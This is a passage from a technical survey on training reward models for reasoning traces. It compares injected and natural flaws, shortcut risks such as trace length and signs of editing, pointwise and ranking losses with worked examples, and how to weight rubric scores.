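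Zhang and colleagues did this for about 180,000 traces and ran about 130,000 comparisons. They kept only the pairs with a consistent winner, which left 103,000 for training and about 1,500 for validation, so roughly one comparison in five ended in a tie or an inconsistent verdict. The process cost around $5,000, or about five cents per pair kept.

Judging each pair in both orders guards against LLM judges' tendency to favour a trace because of its position in the prompt. Discarding ties and inconsistent verdicts also removes close calls, so the training pairs are more clear-cut than many that a reward model will later score.

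The graphs seem to help mainly by breaking ties. When the same judge compared 1,497 validation pairs using only the raw traces, it declared 232 ties and agreed with the graph-based labels on 93% of the rest. Because the labels are the graph-based verdicts, these results don't show whether the graphs break ties correctly.

Natural groups have an advantage over injected flaws because they contain the faults that models really produce and often compare two fairly good traces. But their labels are only the judge's opinion. With an injected flaw, the developer knows in advance which trace should be worse and why, provided the rewriting model introduced the flaw as intended.

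Natural traces also contain clues about which model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues noticed that "therefore" often opens a step in traces from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families but seldom does in GPT-OSS traces, which often use "need" to mark a subgoal. Their paper doesn't describe restricting pairs to traces from a single model. If one model's traces are usually preferred, a reward model could learn to recognise that model's style and score it highly, whatever the reasoning. Pairing traces from the same model would remove this clue but make the pairs somewhat less varied.

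### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

A reward model trained on injected flaws has to recognise the mistakes a policy makes on its own during reinforcement learning. The best evidence that it can fail to do so comes from a study of self-correction, not of reward models. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step.

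Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after an error and checked whether the trained model would flag it. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones, which came from a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, gemma-3's rate fell from 83% for inserted errors to 20% for natural ones. Qwen2.5's rate dropped least on multiplication, from 100% to 78%.

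For multiplication, Wu and colleagues largely ruled out the obvious explanation, that the inserted errors were the wrong kind. They took 100 solutions in which gemma-3 had gone wrong and generated 10,000 inserted errors at each point of failure. In 99% of the cases, at least one inserted error matched the model's exact mistake. They concluded that natural errors depend on context in a way that inserted ones don't. A model goes wrong where it rates the wrong step as likely, while a random error may stand out simply because the model rates it as unlikely.

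This result is a reason for caution about TraceLift, but it may not carry over. The models were small, and each judged errors typical of its own kind. A reward model is usually separate from the policy and may not miss the same errors. TraceLift also creates its flaws by having a language model rewrite a whole passage, so they may be more natural than swapped digits. But when Wu and colleagues asked language models to insert errors, they found the results hard to control. The models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one. Han and colleagues forbid such announcements in their instructions, but their mathematics filters don't check for them.

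### Length and signs of editing

A reward model can learn a shortcut, scoring traces by a feature that correlates with quality in the training data rather than by quality itself. Length is an obvious candidate in TraceLift-Groups, because the flawed mathematics traces average 78.85 words and the references average 49.95.

Almost the whole gap comes from the verbose filler. Without those traces, the flawed average drops to 50.7 words, so average length barely separates the other six types, taken together, from the references. Han and colleagues argue that the long filler is useful because a reward model that favored long traces would rank it above the reference and get the pair wrong. That's true, but a reward model could still get the pair right by rejecting any 200-word trace based on length alone. It could then also reject a long, careful solution from a policy.

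Editing is a more serious worry because a language model rewrote every flawed trace but none of the references. People wrote the references in the mathematics groups, and a reasoning model wrote them in the programming groups. If rewriting leaves any marks, they perfectly separate the good traces from the flawed ones, and a reward model could get excellent results on new groups built the same way just by detecting those marks.

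Some of these marks are easy to imagine. An injected error often makes a later division come out unevenly. If the baker's slip had been 46 instead of 54, the trace would have ended with 5.33 bags, and a reward model could reject that without checking the multiplication. Another possible mark comes from the cleaning. GSM8K annotates its calculations in the form `6*8=<<6*8=48>>48`. Taken literally, the published cleaning rule would turn this into `6*8=6*8=48`, and a model rewriting the passage might well tidy up the repetition. The stutter would then be a sign of a good trace. (The rule in the paper may be a loose description of what the script does.)

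Han and colleagues consider length and topic as shortcuts but do not control for signs of editing, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of whether any reward model trained on injected flaws relies on such signs. The closest work, *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026), examines multiple-choice questions whose right answers come from real documents and whose wrong answers come from a language model. A simple classifier using five surface statistics, including rare words and variation in sentence length, scored 0.562 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

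The classifier scored 0.416 on code, which is worse than chance. Xin checked ten code questions and found that every wrong option was the right one with a single token changed. This is mildly reassuring for TraceLift, since small local edits seem to leave few surface clues. But a reward model processes the full text and can detect far subtler patterns than five statistics capture.

Xin also tested whether a model would use the difference between real and generated text as a shortcut. Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on the original questions and another on a version in which every option, right or wrong, had been reworded by the same process. Both were then tested on questions where every option except one wrong one had been reworded. Accuracy was lower than on fully reworded questions, by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, and Xin concludes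 that training on the original data had not taught the shortcut.

The result is weak evidence because the unaltered wrong option also came from a language model, so a policy that had learned to prefer human writing would not favor it on that basis. Both policies had also learned little. After 60 training steps, they answered 28% and 30% of the original questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and both scored below chance on the reworded questions.

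### Giving both traces the same treatment

The direct remedy is to put the good trace through the same process as the bad one. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, does something similar. It uses a language model to change one attribute of a response, but the rewriting also alters other things, such as grammar and tone, which shift the reward model's score. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the response again to change the attribute back, and compares the two rewrites, so that both texts have been through the rewriting model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also edits both sides, adding a behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one.

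For TraceLift-Groups, this would mean injecting a flaw, asking the same model to repair it, and using the repaired trace as the good one. It would take less work to score some repaired traces with the existing reward model. If they scored much lower than the unedited references despite equally sound reasoning, the reward model would be responding at least partly to signs of editing.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid the imbalance from the start. They build a correct chain of logical steps in symbols, corrupt one step, and recompute everything after it. For most kinds of error, a symbolic prover (a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules) confirms that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. They then translate both chains into prose with the same background and names, so neither text is an edit of the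 other, and they know exactly where the first error is.

A process reward model trained on these pairs was better than the untrained model at picking the best of eight solutions on seven logical reasoning benchmarks. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The solutions came from the ordinary base models, so training on injected errors helped with natural ones here, despite the failures that Wu and colleagues saw. Transfer to mathematics was weaker. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, Llama's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still poor.

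Chi and Wang didn't train a second model on pairs with only one edited side, so their results can't show how much treating both sides equally contributed. The errors in their traces also come from a fixed set of templates, and the method needs reasoning that a symbolic prover can check. Grade-school word problems could probably be written in a form a prover can check, but this would be much harder for a programming plan that weighs one algorithm against another.

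## Learning from absolute scores

The simplest way to train a reward model on annotated traces is to ignore the groups. Each training example is then a problem $P$, a trace $R$ and a pointwise label $y$, and training adjusts the reward model's score $s$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(s(P_i,R_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly a prediction fits its label. Every term involves one trace only. Nothing in the loss depends on which other traces answer the same problem.

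### Regression, classes and score bins

In regression, the model outputs a number and the loss is usually the squared error, $(s-y)^2$. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used regression to predict 19 ratings of chat responses, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted only a new linear layer on top by ordinary linear regression, which ran on a CPU. A common variant, the Huber loss, is half the squared error for errors up to a threshold $\delta$ and grows linearly beyond it, so a badly wrong label affects the fit less.

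In classification, the model outputs a probability for each class. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the labelled class. The developer can take the most likely class as the score, or average the classes using their probabilities as weights.

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score generated images rather than reasoning, but the method would work for any graded output. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on four dimensions, and one part of the training applies cross-entropy to the annotated score. The model's score is the mean of its predicted distribution. Reading the score from the model's written answer instead could turn predictions of both 3.8 and 4.2 into 4. Using the mean improved agreement with human preferences under both reinforcement learning methods tested.

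### TraceLift's score heads

Han and colleagues combine classification with regression. A shared language model reads the problem and the trace, and six small output layers, called heads, turn its internal numbers into predictions. Five heads each predict the class, from 0 to 4, of one rubric dimension. Their loss is the average cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{dim}} = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\log p_{k,y_k}$$

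where $p_{k,y_k}$ is the probability that head $k$ gives to the labelled class. The sixth head predicts the judge's overall score. A sigmoid function squeezes its output between 0 and 1, and a Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ compares the result with the label.

To score a trace, the reward model computes the expected class for each dimension, divides it by 4, and takes a weighted sum:

$$s_{\text{dim}} = \frac{w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_5 e_5}{4}, \qquad e_k = p_{k,1} + 2p_{k,2} + 3p_{k,3} + 4p_{k,4}$$

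Here $e_k$ is the expected class for dimension $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The final score is the plain average of $s_{\text{dim}}$ and the sixth head's output, $s_{\text{total}}$.

Suppose the reward model reads the baker trace with the arithmetic slip, in which 6 × 8 = 54, and the five heads give these invented probabilities:

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected class | Divided by 4 |
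|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.875 |
| Solution strategy | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.800 |
| Step coherence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| Calculation correctness | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| Answer support | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.150 |

Han and colleagues don't state their weights. With equal weights of 0.2, $s_{\text{dim}}$ is 0.505. If the sixth head outputs −0.6 before the sigmoid, $s_{\text{total}}$ is 0.354, and the final score is 0.43.

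The prediction and the label both lie between 0 and 1, so the error never exceeds the Huber loss's threshold of 1. The linear part of the loss therefore never applies, and the loss is exactly half the squared error, with no extra protection against bad labels.

The two halves of the score also use slightly different scales. If the judge gives a trace 8.0 out of 10 on everything, the floor rule puts every dimension in class 4, so the five heads should produce a score of 1.0, while the sixth head should produce 0.80. At 1.9 out of 10, the two targets are 0 and 0.19. The two halves can therefore differ by up to 0.2 even when every head predicts its target exactly.

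On mathematics problems held out from training, the five heads picked the labelled class 66.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common class for each dimension would score at most about 56%, based on the label distribution for the whole mathematics set, so the heads had learned more than the base rates but still often picked the wrong class. The total score differed from its label by 0.105 on average, or about one point on the judge's ten-point scale. This error is small compared with the gap between a reference and a typical flawed trace, but not much smaller than 0.14, the full spread of mean scores across the types of flaw.

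### What an absolute score adds

Suppose two traces for an easy problem deserve 0.9 and 0.7, and two for a hard problem deserve 0.3 and 0.1. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference within each pair, which is 0.2 for both, so the loss would not change if the reward model also gave the hard problem's traces 0.9 and 0.7. Pointwise labels rule out this error because they fix both the zero point and the scale of the scores.

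With absolute scores, a developer can set one cutoff for all problems, such as keeping only traces above 0.7 as training examples, and can tell when every trace for a problem is bad. The level of the scores matters less in plain GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. But TraceLift multiplies the quality score by executor uplift, the change in the executor's success rate when it is given the trace. Adding 0.1 to every score in a rollout group would therefore change the rewards by different amounts, and could change which trace gets the highest reward.

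Absolute scores also record how far apart two traces are. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that converting ratings to preferences gives a pair rated 1 and 5 the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rubric scores for two responses imply a preference between them if both were graded on the same rubric. A preference can't be turned back into rubric scores. The table above also shows a developer something a preference can't, which is that the baker trace reflects an understanding of the problem but fails on the arithmetic.

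These advantages depend on a stable scale, which takes work to create. Han and colleagues' instructions to the judge define only the ends of the scale, with 0 as complete failure and 10 as excellent. Jin and colleagues gave their annotators 15 to 20 example images for each whole-number score on each dimension. The annotators then compared images made from the same prompt and raised or lowered some scores by half a point, so even these absolute scores depend partly on comparisons.

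A scale that works across problems can also make a scorer look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chat responses to 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in its scores came from differences between prompts. When GPT-5 chose among four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

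GPT-5 was a prompted judge, but a trained reward model could show the same pattern. If hard problems tend to have poor traces, the model can fit many pointwise labels by recognising hard problems. This shortcut helps little on TraceLift-Groups, because nearly every group has one good trace and about six bad ones. The risk is greater with traces that models wrote naturally.

### Why noisy labels pull scores toward the middle

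Let $x$ stand for the problem and trace together, and let $Y$ be the label, which may vary even when $x$ stays the same. Write $m(x)$ for the average label given $x$. For any prediction $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-Y)^2 \mid x\big] = \big(s-m(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$$

The cross term vanishes because $Y - m(x)$ averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on $s$, so the best prediction is $s = m(x)$, the conditional mean. This applies directly to TraceLift's sixth head. It also applies to the expected classes from the other five, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies.

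LLM judges give varying labels to the same response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings for each response and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. With enough data, the reward model still learns the score that each trace deserves if the errors for that trace cancel out. But errors at the ends of a bounded scale can't cancel, because any error in a perfect trace's score makes it too low.

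Suppose a judge gives the right score 80% of the time and otherwise picks a random score that averages 0.5. The best prediction is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for a perfect trace and 0.1 for a worthless one, so predictions cover only four fifths of the scale.

Missing information has the same effect. If the judge gives the same plan 0.9 or 0.3 depending on a reference program that the reward model can't see, and the two cases are equally common, the model's best prediction is 0.6, a score the judge never gives.

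Human ratings of chatbot dialogue show how strong the pull can be. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when one rater's score was a full level higher, the other rater's was only half a level higher on average. Anyone using one rater's scores to predict the other's should therefore move them halfway back toward the average. (Automated judges compressed the scale even more, with slopes of 0.29 to 0.44.)

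In practice, the amount a score shrinks depends on how noisy the labels are for that kind of trace, so shrinkage can change how traces rank. For example, a judge might score sound but unusual solutions erratically, which could pull their predicted score from 0.9 down to 0.7. A mediocre, conventional trace with a steady label of 0.75 would then rank above them. Shrinking every score by the same proportion would preserve the ranking, and GRPO would undo the shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. Shrinkage also narrows the gaps between scores, which makes it easier for the reward model's own errors to obscure them.

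### Class order and ties

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes. Suppose the right label is class 4 and two versions of a head both give it a probability of 0.4. The first puts the remaining 0.6 on class 3 and the second puts it on class 0. Both have a loss of $-\log 0.4$, or 0.92, but their expected classes are 3.4 and 1.6.

*REAL* (2026), a paper on training LLM judges, describes a remedy called regression-aware fine-tuning, which adds a squared error on the expected score. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a similar penalty when grading essays from text alone. With unlimited data, neither penalty would be necessary because the head would learn the true probabilities, but TraceLift-Groups covers only 6,000 problems. Han and colleagues add no such penalty to the five heads, but their ranking loss acts on the expected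 classes, so the heads still learn something about order.

Coarse classes also create ties. Under TraceLift's floor rule, raw scores of 6.0 and 7.9 both become class 3, so the class label doesn't train the reward model to tell the two traces apart on that dimension. Asking the judge for a finer scale may not help. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores. Yet GPT-5 could often pick the better response when given both together.

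*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows that many ties can be broken by averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied for 17% of response pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. A 99-point scale lowered Llama's rate to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%. Averaging worked better. It favoured the right response in about 70% of the nine-point ties and beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons overall.

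*TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that the most likely score hides a judge's uncertainty, which is why the average works. If a judge assigns 51% probability to a 4 and 49% to a 5, its most likely score is 4 and its average is 4.49. If the 49% is on a 3 instead, the most likely score is still 4, but the average is 3.51. TraceLift's expected classes preserve the reward model's uncertainty in the same way. The judge's uncertainty is lost earlier, when the judge outputs a single number for each dimension.

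### Turning dimension scores into one number

*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a statistical study of composite indicators, explains why giving five dimensions a weight of 0.2 each usually doesn't make them equally important. A dimension on which every trace scores the same can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. Dimensions that rise and fall together count the same fault more than once. TraceLift's dimensions overlap, so a single arithmetic slip may lower scores that carry 40% of the weight. The study measures a variable's importance by how much the variance of the total would fall if that variable were fixed, and in most of its cases no set of weights could produce the intended importance.

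TraceLift's published label distribution allows a rough estimate of the score gap between good and flawed traces. If the reference traces all get the top class, the flawed mathematics traces score about 0.3 lower on problem understanding, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.74 to 0.98 lower on answer support. The second figure is a range because the paper combines the two lowest classes. With equal weights, answer support would contribute roughly two to three and a half times as much to the gap as problem understanding.

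*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for yes-or-no criteria. The judge's score for a criterion is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, is its average score on responses that satisfy it minus its average score on responses that don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ then has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$.

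Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 2, 2 and 8. Response A satisfies the first two and response B only the third. Measured from a baseline of zero, A scores (2 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and B scores 8/3 = 2.67, so B wins despite satisfying fewer criteria. Fan and colleagues split any such difference in reward into three parts:

$$R_A - R_B = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_A - S_B)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{Ak}-Y_{Bk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \text{residual}$$

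Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, $S$ is the number of criteria a response satisfies, and $Y$ is 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 otherwise. The residual contains the judge's deviations from its typical scores. In the example, the average gain is 4, so the base signal favours A by 1.33, but the imbalance favours B by 2.67.

The imbalance term predicts ranking errors well. PointRubric is a dataset that labels whether responses meet each criterion. With Mistral-7B as the judge on this dataset, the raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, but 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

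Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious fix, made the rankings worse. Even when the rescaling used the true labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. With the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B on a second dataset, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Rescaling divides each score by its criterion's gain, which magnifies the noise in criteria with small gains. A small gain often means that the judge can't assess the criterion well, so unequal gains may help in part by giving less reliable criteria less weight.

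Fan and colleagues raised the two figures to 77.2% and 42.1% by clipping extreme scores, using limits estimated separately for each group. Counting yes-or-no verdicts did much worse than using the raw scores, largely because it created so many ties. All these comparisons define the better response as the one that satisfies more criteria, so they treat all criteria as equally important. TraceLift's dimension scores already lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far one extreme score can distort the total.

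The best rubric weights can change from trace to trace, so finding better fixed weights may not be enough. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a model from educational testing in which criteria differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate good responses from bad ones. An easy criterion helps distinguish poor responses from mediocre ones, while a hard one helps only among the best responses. The paper proves that when criteria differ in this way, no fixed set of weights is optimal at every quality level.

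Wang, Xiong and colleagues let the weights depend on the prompt instead. A small network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each of the 19 ratings, so safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. They also found that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and subtracted enough of the verbosity rating from each to remove the correlation.

TraceLift's sixth head is another way to avoid fixed weights. It learns from the judge's overall score, and the judge can weigh the dimensions differently for each trace. For example, a missing edge case might ruin one program and hardly matter in another. But this flexibility applies to only half of the final score, and the overall score doesn't show how the judge weighed the dimensions.

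## Learning from rankings of traces for the same problem

A judge that is unsure whether to score a trace 0.6 or 0.7 can often still pick the better of two traces. Within-group ranking trains the reward model on such comparisons. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The model gives each trace $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers trace $i$ to trace $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A trace of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model's scores can be negative, so Lambert writes the strength as $p_i = e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ then gives

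$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training looks for the scores that make the judge's actual preferences most probable, which means minimising the negative logarithm of this probability. For one pair, let $m$ be the better trace's score minus the worse one's. The loss and its gradient are

$$L = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m) = -(1-\sigma(m))$$

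Each update raises the better trace's score and lowers the worse one's, with gradients of equal size on the two scores. That size is the probability the model gave to the wrong ordering. It is 0.88 when the worse trace scores 2 points higher, 0.5 when the scores tie, and 0.05 when the better trace leads by 3. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues apply this loss to the pairs in TRM-Preference.

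*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by assuming that the judge perceives the true difference in quality plus random noise with a logistic distribution. A score gap therefore measures how reliably the judge prefers one trace, not how much better that trace is. A trace with one small but obvious slip can end up as far below the reference as one that is pure nonsense. If the judge picks the worse trace 10% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, or 2.2, and if it does so 1% of the time, at a gap of 4.6. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that if the judge never errs, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

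### One group under four losses

Suppose the judge scores the reference trace for the bakery problem 1.0, the trace with the arithmetic slip 0.36 and the trace with the wrong operation 0.23 (the last two are the averages for those types of flaw in TraceLift-Groups). Suppose also that the reward model currently gives them 1.0, 1.2 and 0, wrongly ranking the trace with the arithmetic slip above the reference.

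RankNet, a method from web search, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair of traces with different labels. The reference scores 0.2 below the trace with the slip, for a loss of 0.80, and 1.0 above the trace with the wrong operation, for a loss of 0.31. The trace with the slip scores 1.2 above the one with the wrong operation, for a loss of 0.26. The total loss is 1.37. A simpler version only compares the reference with each flawed trace, for a total of 1.11.

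Plackett–Luce extends Bradley–Terry to a full ranking by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of the three traces, then the better of the remaining two. The reward model gives the correct choices probabilities of 0.386 and 0.769, so the correct ranking has a probability of 0.386 × 0.769 = 0.297 and the loss is 1.21. With only two traces, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

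ListNet turns the judge's scores $y$ and the model's scores $s$ into two sets of probabilities and compares them:

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

(Here $p_i$ is a probability, no longer a strength.) The judge's scores become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.23, the model's become 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14, and the loss is 1.13. The loss gradient for each trace is $p_i - q_i$.

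The table below gives the push on each score, which is the gradient with its sign reversed.

| Loss | Value | Reference | Arithmetic slip | Wrong operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 1.37 | +0.82 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Reference against each flawed trace | 1.11 | +0.82 | −0.55 | −0.27 |
| Plackett–Luce | 1.21 | +0.61 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| ListNet | 1.13 | +0.12 | −0.21 | +0.09 |

All four losses raise the reference's score and lower the slip's, but ListNet also raises the score of the worst trace, the one with the wrong operation. The judge scored the slip only 0.13 above that trace and the model scored it 1.2 above, so ListNet pulls the model's two scores together. Its loss is lowest when every gap between the model's scores equals the corresponding gap between the judge's scores. In this form, ListNet trains the model to match the size of the gaps as well as the order, so it needs graded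 labels.

A group of $K$ traces contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. One reference and four flawed traces therefore make ten pairs, and each trace appears in four of them. If every pair must include the reference, there are only four pairs. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had people rank four to nine responses per prompt, found that scattering such overlapping pairs through the training data made the reward model overfit. The project instead put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. Averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the training.

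Leaving out pairs of flawed traces makes sense for data like TraceLift-Groups, where the judge's average scores for the different flaws are close together and the order between them is often close to random. But the reward model then isn't trained to distinguish a bad trace from a slightly less bad one.

### Why rankings can't set levels across problems

Let $c$ be any number that depends only on the problem, and add it to the score of every trace in the group. Then

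$$(s_i + c) - (s_j + c) = s_i - s_j$$

$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Bradley–Terry and RankNet depend only on score differences, and ListNet and Plackett–Luce depend only on ratios of this kind, so none of the four losses changes. The table shows this too, since the pushes in each row add up to zero and leave the group's average score unchanged.

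Ranking therefore trains the reward model on the order of traces and the gaps between their scores within a problem, but not on score levels across problems. When every comparison belongs to one connected set, a single extra condition fixes the scores. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires them to sum to zero. But training groups never mix problems, so the data leave one free constant per problem, or about 6,000 in TraceLift-Groups. In practice, all problems share the same network, which assigns some score level to each, but the loss never penalises a bad level.

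Arbitrary score levels do no harm in best-of-N selection or plain GRPO, but they rule out using the same cutoff across problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score isn't the probability that the output is right, and that uses that need this probability require a separate calibration step. TraceLift's reward also depends on the level of the quality score, and ranking is only one term in its objective.

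*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that listwise reward models, unlike pairwise ones, learn an absolute reward scale. The second line of the proof shows that this is wrong if "scale" means the level of the rewards. The guide may mean the size of the gaps between rewards, which ListNet learns from graded labels, but the Plackett–Luce model it then presents uses only the order.

Comparing traces from different problems would put their scores on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons. Under its assumptions, responses to different prompts also differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, so annotators label these pairs more accurately. With reasoning traces, though, these comparisons would again let the reward model rely on recognising the easier problem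 instead of judging the reasoning.

### What ignoring the level gains

Training on score differences between traces for the same problem cancels label errors that shift all of that problem's scores equally. For example, if a judge scores every geometry trace 0.2 too high, a pointwise loss trains the reward model to reproduce that error. A loss on differences doesn't, because the extra 0.2 drops out when one trace's score is subtracted from another's.

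*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) compares fitting labels directly, using squared error, with fitting the differences between labels for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues assume that each label is the sum of a part the model can learn, a part that depends only on the prompt, and noise. The prompt-only part can leave the direct method with an error that more data won't remove, but it cancels out in the differences. However, using differences also loses information. If nearly all the responses to a prompt are equally good, few pairs are informative, while the direct method can still compare responses across prompts. For linear scorers, Lee and colleagues prove that neither method is always better.

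They then tried both methods on 1,000 prompts, including mathematics and programming problems, with 1,000 responses to each from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the labels. The experiment measured how much reward each method lost relative to always picking the best response. With at least 64 labelled responses per training prompt, fitting differences lost significantly less under all three models. At 512 responses, it reduced the loss by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. A mathematics group in TraceLift has about seven traces, far fewer than in the range where the advantage was clear. The experiment also used squared differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley–Terry.

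Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compared pointwise and Bradley–Terry losses on reasoning steps. In their example, a correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one scores 0.80. The ranking is already correct, but a pointwise loss still pushes the 0.80 hard toward 0, which may suppress features the steps share. The Bradley–Terry loss only widens the 0.05 gap.

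They fine-tuned one process reward model separately with a pointwise and a pairwise loss, using the same right and wrong steps. On a benchmark of step errors, the original model accepted 69.3% of wrong steps. Pointwise training reduced this to 67.3% and pairwise training to 61.8%. However, the benchmark counts wrong steps that score above a fixed cutoff, and a pairwise loss doesn't control where scores sit relative to a cutoff, so part of the improvement could come from a general fall in scores. In a similar pairwise run, the share of right steps that the model rejected rose from 4.3% to 7.1%. A fairer test would compare the two losses at cutoffs that reject the same share of right steps.

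### Ranking explanations in five tiers

In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic results in favour of ranking. They argue that pointwise training causes score compression, in which good and bad outputs get almost the same score, and that this can stop reinforcement learning from working at all.

Their main data come from e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human explanations of how the two sentences relate. For example, "A man is playing guitar on stage" entails "A musician is performing". Bailleux and colleagues gave each pair five explanations of falling quality:

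| Tier | Source | Example or pattern | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | A person | Playing guitar on stage is a musical performance | 0.70–1.00 |
| Good | Template | States the right relation with a brief reason | 0.50–0.85 |
| Fair | Template | States the right relation and nothing else | 0.30–0.70 |
| Poor | Template | States the wrong relation | 0.10–0.50 |
| Nonsense | Template | Penguin migration and umbrellas | 0.00–0.30 |

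A program draws each explanation's score at random from its tier's range, then makes small adjustments, such as adding 0.03 for a word like "because". The ranges overlap, so a good explanation sometimes outscores a gold one.

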